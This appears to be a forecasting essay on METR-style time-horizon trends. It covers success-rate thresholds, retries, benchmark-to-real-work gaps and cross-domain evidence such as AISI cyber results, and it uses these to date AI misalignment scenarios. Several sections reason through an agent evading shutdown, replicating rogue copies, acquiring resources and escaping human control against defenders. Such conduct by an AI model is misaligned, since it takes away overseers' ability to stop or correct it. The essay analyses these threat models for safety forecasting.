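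The test assumes that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one, which cannot be verified from METR's data. The results would look the same if a task's difficulty for an AI grew faster than its human working time. Zhao suggests cutting the same task to several lengths and running agents on each. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, and reports checking the proofs and results.

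The dispute hardly affects the dates within the range METR has measured, because a forecaster can read an 80% horizon off the curve regardless of what produced its shape. Zhao cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, who argues that the 50% trend barely depends on which account is right, but that every forecast at high reliability does depend on it.

### When every task must succeed

If a scenario consists of n tasks and fails when any one of them does, each task needs a success rate of

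$$s = P^{1/n}$$

for the whole to succeed with probability P, assuming the tasks succeed or fail independently. Ten such tasks need 93% each to give even odds overall. With a fourfold gap, this requires a 50% horizon about 14 times the length of each task, which is 3.8 doublings, or 15 months beyond the date for a single task. With a fivefold gap it is nearer 18 months. For an 80% chance overall, each task needs 98%, and the delay at a fourfold gap grows to 22 months.

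Some evidence from mathematics tests supports multiplying success rates in this way. Holmes and Schmitt cite a benchmark whose problems combine several skills, on which models' solve rates were close to the product of their rates on the individual skills.

If the risk of failure per hour is constant, dividing the work doesn't change its chance of success. Ten 10-hour tasks in a row are as risky as one 100-hour task. This weakens the case for using the longest indivisible task to set the date, because total effort also affects the date whenever the agent has no chance to repair a failed piece.

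The effect is smaller when one task is much longer than the others. If one 100-hour task and nine 10-hour tasks must all succeed, then with a fourfold gap, even odds overall require a 50% horizon of about 250 hours. The trend reaches that horizon five months later than the one needed for the 100-hour task alone. If all ten tasks took 100 hours, the required horizon would be about 1,400 hours.

Successes also tend to cluster, so chains of similar tasks are easier than the formula suggests. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, whose preprint Zhao cites, measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. It was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts were independent and the 50% horizon were four times the 80% horizon, it would be 5.3 times shorter. At a four-month doubling time, the delay is five months instead of almost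 ten. But the four attempts were at the same task, and a scenario's tasks differ from each other, so its delay probably falls between those two figures.

### When the agent can try again

An agent that can fail without consequence can have even odds of completing a task with a success rate below 50% on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a 20% chance on each gives a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 59% chance in four. If the 20% horizon is also four times the 50% horizon, roughly even odds in three attempts require a 50% horizon of only about a quarter of the task's length, which moves the date almost eight months earlier.

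Attempts at the same task are far from independent, though. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If each attempt at a mixed task had an even chance of success, three attempts would raise GPT-5's overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%. If all attempts were independent, three would raise it to 88%.

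Putting Merlet Echavarría's ratio into Zhao's model gives a more realistic estimate of the effect of retries. With a fourfold gap, allowing three attempts makes the tasks the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 1.8 times as long, which brings the date forward by a little over three months instead of eight.

Retries matter most when a scenario also has a long chain of tasks. If the agent gets three independent attempts at each of the ten tasks, it needs only a 59% success rate per attempt, and the 15-month delay shrinks to two months. If the attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, which is more realistic, the delay shrinks to about ten months. The two-month figure is too optimistic unless the agent changes its approach after a failure, making its attempts less alike than METR's repeated runs.

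A retry is harmless only if the agent notices that it failed, still has the resources to continue and has not alerted anyone. In rogue replication, whether retries are harmless depends on the stage. Copies of an agent that are acquiring resources could each fail many times while the effort as a whole continued, whereas a failed attempt to evade shutdown might be the last. Suppose evading shutdown requires completing a 110-hour task with 90% reliability. If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the agent needs a 50% horizon of 990 hours. A 20-hour job in acquiring resources, with three attempts of the realistic kind, needs a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. The required horizons are 6.5 doublings apart, although the tasks' lengths are only 2.5 doublings apart. A forecaster should therefore choose a success rate for each stage separately.

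### Which rate to use

METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, partly because it is the easiest to measure. An agent passes some tasks near that length and fails others, and both outcomes help determine the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is less certain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's 95% interval spanned 2.2 doublings at 50% and 3.2 doublings (9 to 80 minutes) at 80%. At a four-month doubling time, 3.2 doublings is about a year of progress.

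The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar. He thinks the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, so a chart based on 50% success misses what matters. He adds that METR's tasks can still measure the best models at 80% or 95%, even though they were no longer hard enough to measure Mythos Preview at 50%. This headroom is a good practical argument for using 80%. If the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches the 16-hour limit of METR's suite 8 to 10 months later.

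Naam also argues from 80% horizons, which he puts at minutes on real company work, and the AI Futures Project states its required horizons at 80%. Requiring 80% or 90% seems more sensible than 50% for a long indivisible task that an agent can attempt only once, but even 50% may be stricter than necessary for work that many copies can repeat. 80% is also not always the cautious choice, because a forecaster worried about being caught unprepared would want the earlier date that 50% gives.

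An 80% horizon can also mean the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on average across easy and hard tasks, as in METR's curve, or 80% of the time on a typical task. Zhao reports that Jonas Moss separated the two, and that this moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. At a four-month doubling time, that moves the date by about 13 months.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks readers risk reading too much into even the 80% figures, because METR's tasks are so unlike real ones. An agent that meets this stricter threshold on tidy tasks may still fail often on messier ones.

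No one has measured horizons at 95% or 99% well enough to estimate dates from them. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also change the result. An agent that fails one short task in a hundred because of a faulty scoring program may appear not to reach 99% at any length.

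If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 99% horizon is 24 minutes with a fourfold gap, 12 minutes with a fivefold gap and less than one minute with an elevenfold gap. Most of that range lies in the nearly flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's curve, between 2 and 30 minutes. A 99% horizon might therefore stay at a few minutes for some time and then jump to half an hour after a small improvement. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it infers this from the similarity of those two trends.

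## Correcting for messy real-world work

An agent with a high success rate on METR's tasks may still fail at real work, which often involves unclear goals, other people, mistakes with serious consequences and results that are hard to score. METR calls such features messiness. Forecasters can allow for them with a benchmark gap, the ratio between an agent's horizon on test tasks and its horizon on real work at the same success rate. If the gap is 8, an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite has a five-hour horizon on real work. Reaching any given horizon on real work then takes three more doublings than reaching it on the suite, or an extra year at a four-month doubling time. Estimates of the gap run from about 2 to more than 30, and some critics think it is growing.

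### Which kinds of messiness a scenario has

Kwa and colleagues named several systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes five of them. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what a good answer would be. No other agents take part. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Few heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would have been more expensive. The environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it.

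A misalignment scenario would probably differ from METR's tasks in all five ways. An agent keeping itself running outside human control would have limited money and computing power, and its surroundings would change while it worked. Nobody would score its work, so it would have to notice its own failures. Some mistakes would be fatal, but a forecaster who has already raised the required success rate to account for them shouldn't count them again in the gap.

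The most important difference is probably that opponents react. Kwa and colleagues expected competition with other agents to make tasks harder, but they did not measure by how much. In a scenario, people who noticed the agent would try to stop it, perhaps with their own AI systems, and a plan that had been working could fail. Defenders may also improve from year to year, which would raise the required horizon while the trend was approaching it. METR's and the AI companies' figures come from work in which nobody was trying to make the agent fail, so a gap based on them is likely to be too small for a task such as evading shutdown.

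A scenario might also lack some of the messiness of office work. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent pursuing its own goal would not have to guess what a manager meant or satisfy a reviewer's taste. Agents automating AI research would still face these ambiguities, because they would be doing a company's ordinary work.

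### The messiness ratings in the original paper

Kwa and colleagues broke the differences down into 16 messiness factors and used them to score every task that takes people a minute or longer. They compared the messier half of the tasks with the cleaner half. Witkin stresses that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that METR should have made this its main result because METR considers those tasks closer to real work.

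The 30% figure doesn't translate directly into a horizon, because success also depends on task length. An agent with a one-hour horizon would score below 30% on eight-hour tasks even if they were perfectly tidy. For dates, the change in success rates over time matters more. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier half of tasks but did not obviously improve more slowly there. This is consistent with messiness shortening horizons by a constant factor, which would delay every date by the same amount.

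This is modest support for a constant gap. Each half contained only about 50 tasks, and the models were from before spring 2025. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover work that a program can't score.

### Code that passes tests but is not good enough

METR checked the effect of automatic scoring in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and scored the results both with the maintainers' own tests and by hand. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that the code that passed still needed 20 to 30 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

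In March 2026 METR published a larger check with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also showed them human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, and they approved only about two thirds of those. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

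This correction has a moderate effect on a horizon. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half the tasks of some length, and maintainers would accept half of the work that passes. Its real success rate at that length is 25%. If its 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, its 50% horizon for acceptable work is a third as long as its 50% horizon for passing tests. That delays the projected date by 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at a four-month doubling time.

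A misalignment scenario may not need this correction. Maintainers reject code partly because other people will have to read it and look after it for years. An agent that wrote a program for its own use would need it to work, but not to follow a project's conventions. But the correction applies in full to estimates of when AI takes over a company's research, because poor code slows down everyone who builds on it later.

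### Whether AI made developers faster

METR's best-known test of real-world usefulness was a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

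The trial is now mostly of historical interest. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thought the true time savings were probably larger than these estimates.

Neither result gives a benchmark gap, because how much an agent speeds up a person doesn't show how long a task it can finish alone. The participants also knew their projects well. Tasks in the 2025 trial took them about two hours on average. If outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did in METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers, those were 10- to 36-hour tasks on METR's scale. The best models at the time had a horizon of one or two hours, so one would not have expected from METR's measurements that AI could do the tasks unaided.

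### Tasks that call for judgement

All these tests involve software, where someone can eventually run the code. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added work that is harder to score, and Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR staff rated none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, where one of the five tasks used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR 2026).

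Models have improved on the design task. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than what its staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters have only two verbal grades that show improvement, so they can't yet calculate a doubling time for judgement.

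Newsroom America reports that progress on messy work may be slower because reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. This matters most for scenarios that begin with AI speeding up its own development, and less for those made up mostly of work with clear results.

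### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence on real work comes from AI companies that measure their own agents. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, twice the March rate, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI's November post also gives rates for particular kinds of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* report more of these rates.

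| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Success rates vary very widely across the kinds of work in the table. In OpenAI's October figures, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46, so the gap between the best and worst rates would equal more than five doublings if all the tasks were the same length. Their lengths almost certainly differ, since checking on a training run may take minutes, but a single figure for "research tasks" clearly leaves out a lot of variation. Several of the lowest rates are for building and launching things. A forecaster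 whose scenario depends on that kind of work should use those rates instead of the average.

OpenAI's two posts about its research seem to disagree because they measure different things. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but its definition allows for human direction. In October its agents succeeded on only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours, counting only work they finished without anyone stepping in. The October measure is the relevant one for a misalignment scenario, because the agent would have no helpful supervisor.

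The figures describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and this selection may bias the figures in either direction. Researchers may keep work they expect an agent to fail, which would make the rates too high for research as a whole. They may also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that some of the apparent improvement comes from researchers learning what to delegate. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

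### Naam's estimate of the gap

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the company data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated real ability. He puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart released with its Gemini 4 Argon model, similar to OpenAI's but covering a single period. The benchmark horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

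The benchmark figure in the ratio is a projection, but the nine hours it implies for OpenAI's models fit the work-week horizon Faisal relayed.

The real-work figure is more fragile. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the agents used. He reports that the choice of adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much. One can test this roughly by fitting METR's curve through OpenAI's two published success rates, treating all the tasks in each group as having the same length, the middle of the group's range (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The table gives the results for the raw rates and again on the assumption that one task in five was impossible in both groups.

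| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, raw rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, raw rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, if a fifth of tasks were impossible | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 4 months |
| 80%, if a fifth of tasks were impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The raw rates happen to give the same 16 minutes that Naam reached after his adjustment. His figure before the adjustment must have been shorter, so agents probably fail short tasks more often than you would expect from the rates on longer tasks. This would happen if some tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their length.

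Impossible tasks have a large effect on the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, and even a perfect agent would appear to have an 80% horizon close to zero. OpenAI's posts give no reason to pick one fifth in particular. But maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted, so it is plausible that a substantial share of failures are unrelated to the agent's ability.

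The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem. On the raw success rates, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, compared with roughly 40 hours on METR's suite. The gap is therefore a factor of about 18 instead of 33, and it falls to about 10 if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Reducing the gap from 33 to 10 shortens the delay by 1.7 doublings, or about seven months at a four-month doubling time.

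### Whose hours the companies count

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR times experts who have little context on the task, whereas The Rundown AI says OpenAI's tasks take researchers two to four hours. If those are OpenAI's own researchers, they already know the code and the experiments, and an outsider would need longer for the same work. Naam acknowledges the issue and puts the difference between a general programmer and an expert in the field at up to tenfold, which he considers too small to explain the whole gap.

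Outsiders' slower work could explain most of the gap, though. If outsiders took 5 times as long as OpenAI's researchers, a 16-minute task would count as 80 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 6.6-fold. If they took 18 times as long, it would shrink to 1.8-fold. Redwood Research's estimate that horizons are two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies falls within this range. But the ratios of 5 and 18 come from only five repairs, and the difference may be smaller in research, where both groups have to wait for the results of experiments. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about 2-fold to 33-fold.

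A forecaster who ignores the unit can easily count the same difference twice. Someone who has estimated a scenario task in an outsider's hours, as METR's method requires, should use only the part of the gap that remains after the conversion. A remaining gap of 6.6 means a delay of 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at a four-month doubling time, and a remaining gap of 1.8 means a delay of between three and four months. The full gap of 33 applies to estimates in an insider's hours.

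Required horizons taken from published forecasts need the same care. Kokotajlo's requirement of one work-year (2,000 hours) for an automated coder already includes his guess at how METR's hours relate to real work. Dividing it by 33 gives about 60 hours of real work, well below the one month to a few months that forecasters have said an AI needs to replace a programmer. Someone who accepts both the 33-fold gap and the one-month requirement should look for an 80% horizon of about 5,500 hours on METR's scale, 1.5 doublings more than Kokotajlo requires.

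### A constant gap or a slower trend

A constant gap delays every date by the same amount. A gap of 33 is worth five doublings, so it adds 20 months at a four-month doubling time, whether the scenario requires a week of work or a year. The delay is different if horizons on real work also double more slowly than horizons on the benchmark. If L is the required horizon in hours of real work, H the present horizon on the benchmark, G the gap today, and D with a subscript the doubling time on real work or on the benchmark, then

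$$\text{delay} = D_{\text{real}}\log_2 G + (D_{\text{real}} - D_{\text{bench}})\log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

The second term is zero when the doubling times are equal. Otherwise it grows with task length, so errors in estimating the pace of real-world progress matter most for scenarios that need the longest horizons.

The table shows the wait in years for three required horizons at 80% success. The benchmark column starts from 8.8 hours and the other columns start from Naam's 16 minutes, a 33-fold difference.

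| Required horizon | Benchmark trend, doubling every 4 months | Real work, every 4 months | Real work, every 6 months | Real work, every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 167 hours | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 2,000 hours | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 12.9 |

For a month of work (167 hours), assuming a constant gap moves the date from spring 2028 to the end of 2029, and a doubling time of a year moves it to 2036. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, so each extra month of doubling time adds more than nine months to the wait. If 167 hours is how long the work takes an outsider, and OpenAI's researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders, the constant-gap wait shrinks from 3.1 years to between 1.7 and 2.3 years.

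Naam believes the trend really is slower. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts, and that the gap is widening every month. The raw 80% figures for March and October support this, implying a doubling time of a year and a half. The 50% figures imply a doubling time of about five months, or four if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, which would match the benchmark. These doubling times are rough because they come from only two groups of tasks and seven months of data, and the mix of tasks changed during that period.

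A doubling time of four to six months on real work therefore seems better supported than a one-year doubling time. The case for a slower pace is stronger for work that needs judgement, where METR has not yet been able to establish any trend.

Growth rates on two different scales are also hard to compare. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability is only related to what people care about, and that none is an interval scale, on which equal steps always mean equal improvement. A doubling from 10 to 20 minutes of company work may not represent the same improvement as a doubling from 10 to 20 hours on METR's suite, so the gap in hours could widen even if the underlying abilities grew at the same rate. Dating a scenario depends on the trend for the kind of work the scenario contains, whatever that trend implies about general ability.

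### Whether the benchmark bears on such outcomes at all

Witkin doubts that a correction can fix the method. He thinks METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI might replace many workers or threaten everyone, though people share the chart as a sign that it could soon do so. He objects to the artificial tasks, and also to how METR chose them and timed people on them.

Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. HCAST supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, and about a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. Witkin could confirm 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. A model that had memorised some solutions would seem more capable than it was, and unevenly so. This probably affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, since most of the models on the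 chart could have seen the same material. However, larger models may memorise more of it.

Witkin also objects to how METR recruited and paid the people it timed. METR found them mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that only about three people completed each task. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly paid better, although METR also offered bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully. These are fair criticisms of a measure that is supposed to represent skilled workers in general, but they have a limited effect on dates read from the trend. If everyone had taken twice as long as necessary, those dates would move later by one doubling, or four months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis gives little reason to expect a different doubling time.

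METR has accepted part of the criticism about realism from the start. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the chart, it noted that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear. When METR revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged having no rigid criteria for choosing them (METR, 2026). Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, mentions that one of the chart's authors has answered critics of the method and believes the central findings hold. The tests with maintainers and the judgement tasks are METR's attempts to measure what its critics say is missing.

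Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* takes a position between the two. It argues that the 2025 study provides little evidence about when AI will be able to replace most workers, except against the most aggressive forecasts. This reading is more useful than Witkin's because, if agents do worse on real work than on tests, a date read straight from the benchmark is too early, and a forecaster can treat it as a lower limit even without knowing the size of the gap. METR used its tests in much this way when it judged that horizons under 20 hours were too short for a takeover.

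The lower limit holds only if the scenario's work is at least as hard for an agent as METR's tasks of the same length. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check. If that is right, a scenario whose longest indivisible task is of that kind could arrive about 17 months before the date on METR's trend, assuming a four-month doubling time.

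## Whether the software trend carries over to other domains

METR's trend comes mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, but a misalignment scenario may also need laboratory work, persuasion or physical labour. Researchers have measured time horizons in only some of these domains. The table sorts the main kinds of task in these scenarios by the evidence available and gives the treatment that seems justified for each.

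| Kind of task | Time horizon | How to date it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | Measured, for work that a program can score | METR's trend, corrected for messiness |
| Cyber operations | Measured, on undefended test systems | Its own trend, which is close to software's |
| Using a computer by sight | Roughly estimated in 2025 | Software trend with a level offset |
| Physical work | Estimated for self-driving only | Separate doubling time, for driving only |
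| Laboratory science | No reliable one | No trend date |
| Persuasion and negotiation | No reliable one | No trend date |
| Running an organisation | No reliable one | No trend date |

### METR's comparison across benchmarks

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR chose nine existing benchmarks where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and where many leading models had public scores. They included science questions, competition mathematics, programming puzzles, using a computer through its screen, and answering questions about videos. METR also added data on Tesla's self-driving software.

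METR's usual method requires data on which tasks each model passed, but most benchmarks publish only percentages. Where a benchmark gave separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR looked for the horizon and slope that best reproduced those scores. A single overall score can't determine both, so where that was all a benchmark gave, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes and the other half take four hours. With that slope, a model that scores 50% overall has a horizon of one hour, and a model that scores 71% has a horizon of four hours.

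METR tested this shortcut on its own software suite, where it had already measured the horizons. The new estimates were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. At a four-month doubling time, a 25% error shifts the date by little more than a month. The human times were less reliable. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions, of which he got 24 right. For the programming puzzles, he relied on roughly how long such puzzles had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR called each result fairly noisy and put more trust in the overall pattern.

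METR also excluded benchmarks from its main analysis when human time barely predicted success. It dropped a benchmark if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. (At a slope of 0.6, the odds of failure rise by 82%.) At a slope of 0.25, a model's 80% horizon is already 47 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so the measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

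Task length was a poor predictor of success on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from those scores that the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, at a time when the best software horizons were under two hours. The scores imply a slope of about 0.14, at which the 80% horizon would be roughly a thousand times shorter than the 50% one. To check whether long irrelevant stretches of video explained this, METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions and counted only the footage needed for each answer. Each doubling of that footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero.

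| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by sight or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not on a comparable scale | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None |

METR concluded that its software results were probably not an outlier, and that none of the domains it examined showed growth clearly slower than exponential. It put computer use about two years behind the intellectual domains. Some of that lag may come from poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures sampled from one computer-use benchmark. But poor tools may not explain the equally poor results on a benchmark where models can read the text of web pages. METR thought that even in domains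 where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years.

The agreement between domains is limited evidence that the trend holds elsewhere, because benchmark tasks nearly always suit reinforcement learning. METR also suspected that people tend to publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. It had data on very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Computers can also master similar-looking skills many years apart. They beat the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

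The comparison is now more than a year old. METR still quoted the 40-to-100-fold gap for computer use in January 2026, but the best software horizons have since grown from a few hours to about 40 hours. Later work covers some domains, mainly cyber operations and mathematics.

### Cyber operations

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, has applied the time-horizon method to cyber operations. The headline figures in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are 80% horizons on self-contained tasks, each set in its own small test system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others.

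In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months over the same period, so cyber horizons were growing almost as fast.

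Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process.

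That limit is 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. AISI keeps it so that it can compare models over time, and because without it the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The limit is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens AISI allows in its larger simulations, and AISI thinks results would probably still improve beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the capped figures probably understate both how capable models are and how fast they have improved.

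AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks suggests that the horizon passed eight hours in well under a year.

AISI has also built two simulated attacks on small company networks to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete one of them, which has 32 steps. In AISI's tests, a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed the other simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that its estimates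 can change noticeably with a later version of an existing model, without any new release. A trend fitted to release dates can miss such gains.

AISI doesn't calculate horizons from these simulations, because it has only two. The simulated networks have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. AISI plans to add active defences. For now, its results support a date for cyber work against passive targets. Dating a scenario in which people fight back requires the allowance for opponents described under messiness.

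### Mathematics

Holmes and Schmitt also calculated METR-style horizons from their Project Euler data. As of April 2026, the longest 50% horizons were 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The record had grown 47-fold in less than a year. A line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt present this as a description of those models, not as a stable law.

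Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software suite. Its horizon in mathematics was a third to a quarter as long, but that comparison depends on which people set the human times. Project Euler records the time from a problem's publication to each person's first correct answer, including any time before that person began. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used the five fastest solvers, who probably started at once. Using only the fastest solver would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 2.7 hours, and using the fastest 50 would have given it 37.5 hours. For GPT-5.4, the same choice changes the horizon from 2.7 to 107 hours.

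For Opus 4.6 that is a difference of 3.8 doublings, or 15 months at a four-month doubling time, which is enough to turn a lag behind software into a lead. The fastest five are also probably quicker than the people METR times, so the true offset on METR's scale is likely smaller than threefold.

The software around the model may make a difference here too. GPT-5's horizon was 86 minutes when an elaborate program managed its attempts, breaking problems down and retrying, and 34 minutes with a simpler one. The two sets of attempts differed in other ways, so Holmes and Schmitt don't claim that the program caused the gain.

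### Where human time may not predict difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian argue that a time horizon means little in a new domain unless the time people take on tasks predicts which ones will be hard for an AI. METR's software tasks meet this condition well overall. Other kinds of work may not. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, not every measure of a job's size predicts AI success. METR found no significant relation between the price of freelance programming jobs and whether OpenAI's o1 could complete them.

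BRIDGE, the method that infers human times from AI results, doesn't get round this problem, because it converts difficulty into hours with the line fitted to METR's suite. Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months when they applied it to software tasks, machine-learning tasks and tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had designed to resemble their own work. This result can't show that human time predicts difficulty in professional work. They also found that success fell off less steeply with length on the professional and machine-learning tasks, which would make the gap between reaching 50% success and reaching a high success rate much longer.

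Laboratory work includes steps that take a few minutes but need practised hands, and long procedures that are easy for anyone who follows the instructions. An AI without a body can't do either alone, so researchers have measured how much AI helps people. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding kind of virology experiment with AI as with the internet alone. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems.

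A fivefold gain can't be used in the trend-date formula because it isn't a task length in hours. Its significance also depends on the starting point, since it could raise novices' success rate from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. And writing a plan is only part of an experiment. The finding is still useful for scenarios in which people do the physical handling, because it suggests that AI could already do its share of some laboratory work.

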